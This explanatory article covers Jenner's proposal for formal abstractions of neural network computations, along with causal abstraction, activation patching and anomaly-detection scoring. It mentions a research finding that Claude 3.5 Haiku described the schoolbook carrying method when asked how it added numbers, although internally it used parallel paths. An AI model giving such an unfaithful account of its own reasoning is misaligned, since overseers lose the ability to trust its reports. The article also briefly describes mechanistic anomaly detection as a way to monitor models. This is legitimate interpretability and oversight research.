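# Abstractions of computation as a formal basis for explaining neural networks: the proposal, its uses and the evidence

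## Neural networks as computations, and three uses for a simplified description

An abstraction of a computation is a simplified description that keeps some of the information in the computation's states and discards the rest. Pseudocode, for example, gives a program's operations in order but leaves out how the machine stores each number. Several AI researchers have proposed using abstractions to define formally what counts as an explanation of why a neural network produced a particular output. Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023) made the most direct proposal, a general theory of the abstractions of any computation. Jenner hoped the theory would help automate interpretability (the study of how networks work internally) and detect outputs with unusual causes, but in 2025 reported failing to beat simpler methods with it. Related work uses abstractions to test proposed explanations, prove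 facts about networks and predict their errors.

### Networks as sequences of steps

A neural network is a program that performs arithmetic on lists of numbers in successive stages called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations vary with the input.

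Three neurons are enough to compute how far apart two numbers x and y are. In Network A, the first layer has two neurons with these activations:

- h₁ = max(0, x − y)
- h₂ = max(0, y − x)

The neuron h₁ has weights of 1 for x and −1 for y, h₂ has weights of −1 and 1, and both biases are 0. A third neuron, the output, adds h₁ and h₂ with weights of 1 and applies no rectifier. On the input (7, 4), the first layer yields h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, and the output is 3. On (2, 6), it yields h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 4, and the output is 4. Each run is a sequence of states, which for the first input is (7, 4), then (3, 0), then 3.

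Transformers, the networks behind current language models, follow the same scheme on a far larger scale. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes them in plain terms. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer revises these lists. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks of ordinary neurons process each token's list separately. The last step converts the final list into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. For transformers, "activation" often means a whole list of numbers, such as the list for one token at one layer.

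Anyone who has the weights can write out every state of a run. Jenner argued that such a record explains little because people reason badly about weights and networks are often huge. Abstractions address the size, but Jenner was less confident that they would help with the unfamiliar format of the weights. Millière and Buckner (2024) make a similar point in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. They consider a complete mathematical description of a language model useless on its own as an explanation of what the model does in a specific context.

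### Same behaviour, different steps

A description of a program's input-output behaviour gives the output for each input, while a description of its internal steps also covers the intermediate states. Programs with identical input-output behaviour can have different internal steps. For example, bubble sort and selection sort both sort a list, but bubble sort repeatedly moves along the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while selection sort finds the smallest number not yet in place and swaps it into the next position from the front.

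| | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 3, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
| After pass 1 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| After pass 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| After pass 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The statement "after one pass the largest number is in last place" is true of bubble sort on every list, but false of selection sort on this list. Someone who saw only the sorted lists could not tell which program produced them.

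Jenner used sorting to distinguish two kinds of detail that an abstraction can discard. Pseudocode with the line "sort this list" can specify the behaviour exactly and leave the choice of algorithm open, so it discards only details of the implementation. An abstraction can also discard details of behaviour, such as every digit of the output after the fifth. An abstraction that does this must also discard some detail about the steps, because the exact steps determine the behaviour.

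Networks can differ in the same way. Network B also has two neurons in its first layer, g₁ = max(0, x − y) and g₂ = max(0, x − y + 10), and its output is 2g₁ − g₂ + 10. It gives the same answers as Network A for all x and y between 0 and 10, but their answers can differ outside that range.

| Input | First layer of A | Output of A | First layer of B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | 3, 0 | 3 | 3, 13 | 3 |
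| (2, 6) | 0, 4 | 4 | 0, 6 | 4 |
| (0, 15) | 0, 15 | 15 | 0, 0 | 10 |

With trained networks, researchers have disagreed about whether the steps differ at all. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 59 hours. The networks usually represented the numbers as points around a circle. In a network with standard attention, Zhong and colleagues found what they called the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two points. In a network with constant attention they found a Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and uses the direction of the average. When the points lie nearly opposite each other, their average falls close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a candidate answer c for the sum of a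 and b:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the conclusion. They studied groups of related neurons together, including those in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's first-layer totals, and the points formed the disc produced by adding two points on a circle. They argue that both designs implement the same algorithm and that the Clock circuit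 does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mix levels of description. It uses three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the physical system carries this out. The dispute is partly about measurements and partly about which details two computations must share to count as the same algorithm. A formal definition of abstraction would have to specify those details.

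### Circuits and the replacement of activations

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces a given behaviour. In Network A, the neuron h₁ and its connection to the output form a circuit for inputs in which x is the larger number. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the term originally covered connections between features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Later work extended it to connections between larger components such as attention heads. Jenner counted circuits among abstractions because a circuit discards all information about the rest of the network, and hence about how the network behaves on most inputs.

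The basic experiment for finding or checking a circuit, usually called activation patching, is to replace an activation and observe the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names, including interchange intervention, the usual term in work that tests a proposed algorithm against a network. Lincroft and colleagues describe it with two prompts and three runs. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in this context, to produce the change.

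The same experiment on Network A shows how much the result depends on the choice of inputs. On input (7, 4), the output is 3. Overwriting h₁ with its value from the run on (2, 6), which is 0, lowers the output to 0, so h₁ matters here. Overwriting h₂ instead with its value from a run on (9, 1) changes nothing, because h₂ is 0 in both runs. Overwriting h₂ with its value from (2, 6), which is 4, raises the output to 7. But this puts the network in the state (h₁, h₂) = (3, 4), which no input can produce, because x and y cannot each exceed the other.

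Experimenters also want to know whether the effect they measure by replacing one component can be reused when describing the rest of a circuit. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) concludes that replacing single components cannot in general settle this. A direct test was reassuring for one connection in a well-known circuit that picks out the name of a sentence's indirect object. The effect along that connection changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

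Replacement has produced some clear results in large models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the features representing Texas and activated features representing California, which they took from a prompt about Oakland. The output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which supports the view that the model identified the state as an intermediate step. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

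### Three uses and their baselines

Researchers have used abstractions to explain an output, certify a property of outputs, and flag outputs that a network produced for unusual reasons. Each of these uses has its own baselines, which are simpler methods that a new method has to outperform.

The simplest baseline for explaining an output is to run the network on many inputs, including altered versions of the one in question, and summarise the pattern. Samples of Network B with x and y between 0 and 10 would suggest that it computes the distance between two numbers. This summary is correct for every pair in that range but wrong for (0, 15), where the network outputs 10. Someone who read the weights could have predicted that output, and an account of internal steps has to offer some advantage of this kind to justify the extra effort. It is even easier to ask a language model how it reached its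 answer, but the reply may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the network computed the output. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

Another baseline is the probe, a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it. Suppose Network A had a spare neuron h₃ = max(0, x + y) whose weight in the output is 0. For positive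 inputs, a probe could read x + y exactly from h₃, but replacing the value of h₃ would never change the output. This weakness may not matter when the aim is only to predict something, such as whether an answer will be wrong, and a probe is then a serious alternative to any causal account.

Certifying a property means proving mathematically that it holds for every input in some range. Sampling can find a counterexample but cannot rule one out, so the baseline is brute force, which checks every input. For example, running Network A on all 121 pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 10 would prove the claim that its output never exceeds 10 on those inputs. Brute force soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts ten tokens long.

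An abstraction can cover many inputs in one argument. One simple kind keeps only the range of each activation. Since x − y lies between −10 and 10, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 10, and the output lies between 0 and 20. This bound holds for fractions as well as whole numbers, but it is too loose to prove the claim. The mechanism also ensures that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, which lowers the upper bound to 10. For larger networks, the practical question is whether knowing the mechanism gives a good enough bound with much less work than brute force. Jenner cited abstract interpretation, a similar technique from program verification, as a precedent, but doubted that anyone would formally verify the most important properties of neural networks.

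Flagging outputs with unusual causes is called mechanistic anomaly detection. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, and ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes it informally. A detector starts from trusted inputs, a reference set on which researchers treat the network's behaviour as normal. Suppose x was larger than y in every trusted input to Network A, so h₂ was always 0. The new input (2, 6) produces an ordinary output, 4, but does so through h₂. Someone who monitored only the outputs would miss this difference.

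The usual baseline for this use is a statistical fit to activations. It records the average and spread of each activation on trusted inputs and scores a new input by how far its activations deviate from them. Such a fit would catch h₂ = 4 without any account of what h₂ does. It would also raise a false alarm whenever the spare neuron h₃ took an unusual value, although h₃ has no effect on the output. A detector built on an abstraction might improve on the fit here, because it could in principle ignore h₃. A probe can also serve as a detector if researchers already have labelled examples of anomalies to train it on.

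### Scoring a detector

Researchers commonly grade detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. For example, if a detector gives two anomalous cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal cases scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair an anomalous case with a normal one. The anomaly at 0.9 outscores all three normal cases and the anomaly at 0.4 outscores two, so the detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

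AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed without choosing a threshold for raising the alarm. It also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and raises false alarms on 1% of normal outputs has an AUROC of at least 0.89. If only one output in 10,000 is anomalous, the same detector raises about a hundred false alarms for each anomaly that occurs.

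## The 2023 proposal for a general theory of abstractions of computation

Jenner published the *Research agenda* in February 2023, after about two months of work on the idea and before proving any theorems or running any experiments. Jenner wanted a framework that could describe every abstraction of a given computation, and a criterion for which abstractions are most useful for a given purpose. The next step would be an algorithm that finds good abstractions of a network. People would not necessarily have to understand these abstractions, because a program could use them to prove theorems or flag anomalies. Most interpretability researchers, by contrast, look for explanations that people can follow.

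Jenner had introduced the central condition in October 2022, in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*. A good simplified model can be run forward by itself, meaning that letting the world change and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then predicting within the model. The example is a robot that uses a camera to catch a ball. The robot needs a model that predicts where it should move, but tracking every pixel seems unnecessary, so its designer has to decide which variables to keep. Jenner returned to the idea in *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* (2023) and applied the condition to computations in the agenda.

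### States, steps and consistency

Jenner's definition of a computation has five parts:

- a set M of memory states
- a step function f, which turns each state into the next one
- a stopping test, which picks out the states in which the computation has finished
- an input map, which turns an input into a starting state
- an output map, which reads the answer off a final state

A program that adds up a list of whole numbers fits this definition. Each state consists of the numbers still to be added and the total so far. The input map sets the total to 0. The step function removes the first number from the list and adds it to the total, or changes nothing if the list is empty. The stopping test checks for an empty list, and the output map returns the total.

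An abstraction is a function A, the abstraction map, from M to some set M′ of abstract states. It usually sends many states to the same abstract state, which is how it discards information. Most such functions have nothing to do with how the computation works, so Jenner added a consistency condition. There must be a step function f′ for the abstract states such that, for every state m,

A(f(m)) = f′(A(m))

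The left side is the result of running one step of the real computation and then applying A. The right side is the result of applying A first and then running one step of the abstract computation. Equivalently, whenever A maps two states to the same abstract state, it must also map the states that follow them one step later to the same abstract state.

Suppose an abstraction of the adding program replaces every number with its parity, that is, whether it is odd or even. On the list 7, 4, 6, the two computations run side by side:

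| | Numbers left | Total | Parities left | Parity of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7, 4, 6 | 0 | odd, even, even | even |
| After step 1 | 4, 6 | 7 | even, even | odd |
| After step 2 | 6 | 11 | even | odd |
| After step 3 | none | 17 | none | odd |

This abstraction is consistent because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the numbers added. Someone who knew only the starting parities could carry out the whole abstract run and correctly conclude that the total is odd.

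An abstraction that keeps the full list of remaining numbers but records only whether the total exceeds 50 is not consistent. Suppose that 5 is the only number left. Totals of 40 and 49 give the same abstract state, "not above 50, with 5 to come". After the next step the totals are 45 and 54, which give different abstract states. The function f′ would have to map one abstract state to two different ones, so no such function exists.

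Two abstractions satisfy the condition for any computation but are useless. One leaves every state unchanged and uses f itself as the abstract step, so it simplifies nothing. The other sends every state to a single abstract state, so it retains no information. Jenner required an abstraction to be minimal under some measure of size or complexity, which excludes the first, and to help predict some aspect of the output that people care about, which excludes the second. Jenner admitted that these two requirements were vague and that this hid much of the difficulty.

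### Abstractions of a computational graph

Most of Jenner's examples concern computational graphs, which have no cycles and in which each node computes a value from the nodes that feed into it. A state assigns each node either a value or the label "undefined", and each step computes the value of one more node in a fixed order. Network A, the three-neuron network that computes the distance between x and y, is a small example.

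The black-box abstraction maps every state to the output the computation will eventually produce. For Network A on (7, 4), the abstract state is 3 throughout, so the abstract step changes nothing and the condition holds exactly. A coarser version keeps only some property of the final output, such as its first few digits. Neither version contains information about the intermediate steps.

A subcircuit abstraction keeps the values of some nodes and discards the rest. It needs a substitute for any discarded value that feeds into a node it keeps. Suppose an abstraction of Network A discards h₂ and treats it as 0. Its output is then h₁ alone, which is correct whenever x is at least as large as y. But on (2, 6) the network outputs 4 and the abstraction outputs 0, so the abstraction is not consistent. Jenner suspected that a value from the network's run on another input would usually be a better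 substitute than zero. Causal scrubbing, a test of proposed explanations, uses such values. Using them requires a distribution from which to draw the other inputs.

A modular abstraction divides all the nodes into groups and treats each group as one node, hiding what happens inside it. Suppose a larger network contains Network A and then checks whether the distance exceeds 5. An abstraction could merge h₁, h₂ and their sum into a single node called "distance", which stays undefined for two steps and receives its value on the third. Because "undefined" doesn't indicate which of the three steps comes next, Jenner added a counter to the abstract state to record how far the computation had got, but considered this fix inelegant.

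Jenner had compared these two kinds of abstraction in *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (2022). A subcircuit is like one chapter of a book, which fixes part of the text exactly and leaves the rest open, while a modular description is like a summary, which loosely constrains the whole text. By analogy, Jenner expected a subcircuit to predict the output well on a narrow set of inputs, and a modular description to predict rough properties of the output on many inputs. Jenner offered this only as an intuition. One reader thought the reverse more natural, arguing that a small part of a network can act as a simple filter on many inputs, while a high-level model works only within a limited domain.

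Another example concerns trees of AND gates, which output 1 only if all their inputs are 1. A designer can arrange the gates in a balanced tree or in a long chain. Jenner wanted an abstraction that records only that every gate is an AND gate and ignores how the gates are arranged. The abstraction takes the AND of all the values that later gates still need. With inputs of 1, 1, 0 and 1, this gives 0. After a gate combines the first two inputs into a single 1, the values still needed are 1, 0 and 1, and their AND is again 0. In any tree of AND gates the result stays the same throughout, so an abstract step that changes nothing is consistent with the computation. A NOT gate would flip the result on some inputs, and this abstract step would fail.

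On a tree of AND gates, the result always equals the final output, so this abstraction maps every state to the same value as the black box does. The two use different rules to find that value. Jenner's rule is consistent on AND trees but fails once the graph contains a NOT gate, so its consistency is evidence about which gates the graph contains. The black box provides no such evidence because it is consistent for every computation. The formula A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)) cannot distinguish the two rules, because it depends only on the values of A and not on how they are computed.

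### The minimal abstraction

Jenner made minimality precise by ordering abstractions according to how much information they retain. An abstraction A₁ is at least as detailed as A₂ if some function h recovers A₂ from it, so that A₂(m) = h(A₁(m)) for every state m. For example, an exact total is at least as detailed as its parity, because the total determines the parity. Some abstractions are not comparable, such as the parity of a total and whether the total exceeds 50, because neither determines the other. It was therefore unclear whether the consistent abstractions that retain a given piece of information always include a single least detailed one.

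In March 2023 Jenner, posting as ejenner, in *ejenner's shortform*, proved that they do. A direct construction shows why. Let g(m) be the information about a state m that the abstraction must retain. Define an abstraction A* that lists the value of g now and after every later step:

A*(m) = (g(m), g(f(m)), g(f(f(m))), …)

The argument has three parts:

- **Consistency.** A real step removes the first entry of the list and moves the others forward. An abstract step can do the same without access to the full state.
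- **Minimality.** Let B be any other consistent abstraction that retains g. Starting from B(m), repeated abstract steps give B(f(m)), B(f(f(m))) and so on, and each of these gives the corresponding value of g. So B(m) determines the whole list A*(m), and B is at least as detailed as A*.
- **Uniqueness.** Two least detailed abstractions would each determine the other, so they would contain the same information.

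Jenner's own proof is more general in form. In it, an abstraction divides the states into classes and does not distinguish between members of the same class. An operation called completion splits any class whose members move into different classes at the next step. An abstraction is consistent if completion leaves it unchanged. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered sets, then implies that there is a least detailed consistent abstraction.

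The adding program shows what the minimal abstraction can look like. If g records whether the current total exceeds 50, and no number on the list is negative, then the list A*(m) amounts to a countdown of the steps until the total first exceeds 50, or "never". With a total of 40 and the numbers 5, 3 and 9 left, the countdown is 3, because the next totals are 45, 48 and 57. Each abstract step lowers it by one until it reaches 0. The countdown is consistent, unlike g, but the program doesn't store anything like it, so whoever applies the abstraction map has to add up the remaining numbers to find it.

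The theorem becomes trivial when people care only about the output, as Jenner noticed after drafting the longer proof. The abstraction map can take any state, finish the computation from there and return the desired aspect of the output. The result is the same at every step of a run, so an abstract step that changes nothing is consistent. Any other abstraction that determines this aspect of the output also determines the map's result, because the two are the same. The map is therefore minimal and is a version of the black box.

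This undermined Jenner's hope, expressed in the agenda, that the right form of minimality and usefulness might be enough to yield abstractions that reflect the structure of the computation. Jenner had also worried that this ordering would often select the full computation, but it can also select an abstraction that keeps very little detail. In the adding program, a single bit giving the parity of the final total is less detailed than the parity abstraction, which keeps the parities of all the remaining numbers. Minimality therefore favours the single bit, although only the parity abstraction follows the program's additions.

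Jenner's remedy was to require the abstraction map to be simple to describe or compute. The parity map is simple because it needs only the last digit of each number, while the black-box map usually isn't because it includes the rest of the computation. The other requirements are still needed, because the map that leaves every state unchanged and the map that sends every state to one point are also simple. A complete definition would have to weigh the simplicity of the map against the size and usefulness of the abstraction, and Jenner did not specify how. Jenner later reported being much less convinced that minimal abstractions under this ordering were useful for anything.

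### The argument for describing mechanisms

People ultimately want good behaviour from a network, so it is not obvious that an abstraction should describe the network's steps. Jenner gave the example of a simple Python program that uses a completely different algorithm from the network's but is guaranteed to approximate its outputs well. Such a program would still be very useful. The case for including mechanisms in an abstraction therefore depends on whether anyone could obtain that guarantee without them.

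Jenner hypothesised that the most tractable way to approximate a complicated computation's behaviour robustly is to approximate its internal structure. Jenner based this on little more than intuition and some examples, and applied it only to approximations that have to hold across many inputs. For a narrow range of inputs, one could train a smaller model to imitate the network. But nothing guarantees that the imitation will match the network on other inputs, just as Networks A and B agree on all numbers from 0 to 10 but disagree on (0, 15).

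Jenner also conjectured that if there is a short proof that two graphs have the same input-output behaviour, the proof essentially works by showing that the graphs are structurally very similar at some low level of abstraction. For example, checking that two trees of AND gates with 100 inputs behave identically on every input would take about 10³⁰ cases. A short proof needs only the facts that both trees consist of AND gates and that the grouping of an AND doesn't affect its result.

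Networks A and B fit it too. For x and y between 0 and 10, the first-layer activations of B convert directly into those of A:

- h₁ = g₁
- h₂ = g₁ − g₂ + 10

Adding these gives 2g₁ − g₂ + 10, which is B's output. This short proof that the networks behave the same matches the intermediate states of one to those of the other. When y exceeds x by more than 10, the equation for h₂ fails and the outputs differ.

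Sorting algorithms give a reason to doubt the conjecture. To prove that bubble sort and selection sort always agree, we can prove that each returns the original numbers in increasing order, since only one list fits that description. This proof compares each program with a specification of the task, without comparing the two programs' steps. Jenner also stated a weaker version, in which some proof of similar length shows equality through an abstraction even if the original proof does not. Jenner would not have been surprised to find any reasonable formal version false, but guessed that the conjecture often holds for programs found in practice.

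### Objections and replies

Jenner expected almost every useful abstraction to be leaky, meaning that it satisfies the consistency condition only approximately. Jenner's *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* uses the addition of rounded numbers as an example of the condition, but even this example is leaky. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 gives 0.8, which rounds to 1, while rounding to whole numbers first gives 0 + 0 = 0. One reader of the agenda argued that leaks and the problems they cause should be central to the study of abstraction. The reader thought a safety result that depends on exact consistency had only a 20% chance of being useful and would probably leave out 90% of the work.

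Jenner agreed that nearly all abstractions leak but defended starting with the exact case. Some problems, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, already arise there, and their solutions might carry over to leaky abstractions. For these, Jenner proposed using a probability distribution over inputs or states and letting the abstract step return probabilities for the next abstract state.

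Jenner acknowledged that errors might accumulate over many steps, and the adding program shows how. Suppose an abstraction keeps only the next number and whether the total exceeds 50. The total is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 50, and a series of 5s follows. The first 5 takes the total past 50 in 5 cases out of 51, so the abstract step would give this a probability of about 10%. If the total hasn't passed 50 after nine 5s, it must be between 45 and 50, and the tenth 5 will take it past 50 in five cases out of six. But the abstract state is the same as at the beginning, so the abstract step would still give about 10%. Solving the exact case would not reveal this problem, which supports the reader's view that leaks need separate study.

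Another limitation is that the definition pairs every real step with exactly one abstract step. A description of bubble sort by its state after each pass breaks this rule, because a pass over four numbers takes three comparisons. The list 4, 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 4, 1, 2, then 3, 1, 4, 2, then 3, 1, 2, 4. If the abstraction map treats the in-between lists as the start of the pass, the abstract step must leave the state unchanged for the first comparison but change it for the third, although the abstract state is the same before both. If the map treats them as the end of the pass, the same conflict arises when the next pass begins. Jenner encountered this problem with Turing machines that simulate other machines, where one step of the simulated machine takes several steps of the simulator.

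Temporal abstraction would allow several real steps to count as one abstract step. A reader suggested requiring only that some number of real steps lead to the next abstract state. Jenner found this reasonable but pointed out that the in-between states would still need abstract values, which might sometimes be impossible to assign. Jenner preferred to let each abstraction specify the moments at which the map applies, such as the end of each pass in bubble sort. This solves the problem of definition, but someone still has to choose the moments, and Jenner thought that doing so efficiently might matter more in practice than the definition, even for simple graphs.

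Another reader questioned whether an abstraction should be a function on states. Such a function puts each state in exactly one class, and mathematicians call the resulting set of classes a quotient. But several descriptions can apply to the same state. A total of 40, for example, is both "at most 50" and "between 30 and 45". The reader recommended abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that allows several descriptions of one state. Jenner replied that the set of all quotients, some finer than others, seemed to do much the same thing, so the disagreement might be mainly about what counts as a single abstraction. Jenner still considered quotients right for discarding unimportant details, but had not yet studied abstract interpretation closely.

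That reply works for separate descriptions of a single state, since each can be a quotient with two classes. It works less well for safe bounds, such as the upper bound of 20 on Network A's output, which is true but looser than necessary. Such a bound can be useful in a proof, but Jenner's condition requires the abstract step to match the real one exactly.

Jenner also worried that the theory might be too general to help. There might be little to say about abstractions of large classes of computations, or good abstractions might be too hard to find. Even a successful theory might only lead interpretability researchers to methods they already used. Jenner replied that researchers had turned similarly vague ideas into useful mathematics before, for example in information theory and the study of causality. A general definition is also easier to test because it has to fit more examples. A theory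 of networks alone might be too narrow for systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search procedure. Jenner planned to narrow the theory if the general approach proved too messy.

The value of the general approach depends largely on whether useful abstractions exist beyond subcircuits and modules, which researchers already study. Jenner left this question open and had no concrete plans for experiments, but suggested using Tracr, which turns ordinary programs into transformers, for future tests. Because researchers would have written the original program, they could check whether an automatic search recovered its abstractions from the transformer's weights.

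About a year and a half into a PhD in AI safety, Jenner reported becoming less excited about theoretical work, mainly because it seemed less useful, or harder to do usefully, than expected. Jenner made exceptions for some research, including ARC's. In 2025, Jenner regretted having spent so much time using abstractions to detect anomalies.

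## Causal abstraction: testing a proposed algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Its central condition resembles Jenner's consistency condition but also requires the two models to agree when an experimenter interferes with them. In interpretability, the detailed model is a neural network and the simple model is an algorithm that a researcher proposes. The researcher replaces some of the network's activations and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

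The theory comes from general research on causality. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) defined "exact transformations", which relate two causal models that can both accurately describe the same system. Beckers and Halpern (2019) introduced a stricter notion, in which each variable of the simple model corresponds to its own cluster of variables in the detailed one. Researchers have applied such abstractions to weather patterns, human brains and epidemics. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, extended the theory to neural networks, where a concept often involves many neurons and a neuron often contributes to several concepts. They expect networks to suit the theory better than weather or brains do, because researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly.

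### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of other variables. Network A, which computes the distance between x and y, is a causal model with five variables: x, y, h₁, h₂ and the output. An algorithm that adds three numbers a, b and c can also be a causal model, with these mechanisms:

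- S = a + b
- O = S + c

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and O is 6. Setting S to 9 changes O to 12, although a and b are still 1 and 2.

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires two translations. The first, τ, is the abstraction map, which turns the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

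τ(network's values under i) = algorithm's values under ω(i)

We get the left side by intervening in the network, running it and then simplifying the result. We get the right side by simplifying the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it. Jenner's condition has the same form, but with a step of the computation in place of an intervention.

Causal models have no fixed time steps, so they avoid one difficulty with Jenner's definition, which cannot describe bubble sort by its state after each pass. Geiger and colleagues represent every comparison and every partly sorted list in bubble sort as a variable. They then drop the variables for steps within a pass, leaving a model of the list after each pass.

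Interventions can also show that a description is wrong even though it fits every ordinary run. Suppose Network A has a third neuron, h₃ = max(0, x + y), and its output is half the sum of h₁, h₂ and h₃. For positive x and y, the output is the larger number. Geiger and colleagues use this network to illustrate three operations that together can produce any abstraction of this kind: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They drop h₃, merge h₁ and h₂ into a single variable, and reduce that variable to one bit, which records whether x is the larger number. The resulting algorithm determines which number is larger and returns it.

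This algorithm gives the right output for every input, but its last operation violates the condition. An experimenter can run the network on (2, 6) and replace h₁ and h₂ with 3 and 0, their values from a run on (7, 4). The bit now indicates that x is larger, so the algorithm returns 2, but the network outputs (3 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5.5 because it uses the size of the difference as well as its direction.

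### A swap between two sums

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with those from another input, the source. The replacement activations should represent the value that the algorithm gives the variable on the source.

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that certain activations hold S, the sum of the first two. The test has four steps:

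1. Run the network on the base (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source (4, 5, 6) and record the activations in question. According to the algorithm, S is now 9.
3. Run it on the base again, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the output is 12, since the algorithm adds the new S to the old c and 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would suggest that the activations have no effect here, and an output of 15 that they carry c as well. An output of 12 agrees with the proposal, but this particular trial is weak evidence. Each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so moving any two of them gives 12. The source (5, 4, 10) also has S = 9 and is more informative:

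| What the activations carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 4, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 10 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 13 |
| a and b | 12 | 12 |
| b and c | 12 | 15 |
| a and c | 12 | 17 |
| a, b and c | 15 | 19 |

Swapping activations can't show whether the network has already added a and b, whichever source input is used. If the activations hold the two numbers separately, swapping both has the same effect on the output as swapping their sum.

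Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. When the base and the source are the same input, a trial only checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer on that input. Geiger and colleagues treat the measure as one of many possible grades of faithfulness. To define a grade, a researcher chooses how to compare the two results, how often each intervention occurs, and which statistic to report, such as the average or the worst case. Interchange intervention accuracy counts exact matches of the output and reports the average.

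In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible swap. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand that receives two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Their algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results, which are its intermediate variables. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 swaps for each variable, and 531,441 swaps that replace both variables using separate source inputs. They report that their code confirmed that the network matched the algorithm in every case.

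### Learning where a variable is

Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on the shapes task. They could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm, so they could not pick out the neurons for each variable. A variable may correspond to a combination of activations instead of a set of neurons.

They illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 only if two bits are both 1. It stores the bits in two neurons, but in coordinates turned by 20 degrees, so the value of each neuron depends on both bits:

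| Bits | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the base's first bit with the source's should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. Copying neuron 1 from the source sets the two neurons to 0.94 and 0.94, which doesn't correspond to any pair of bits, and the model outputs 0. If the experimenter undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the neurons are set to 1.28 and 0.60 and the output is 1.

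In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other researchers introduced in 2023, learns one as follows:

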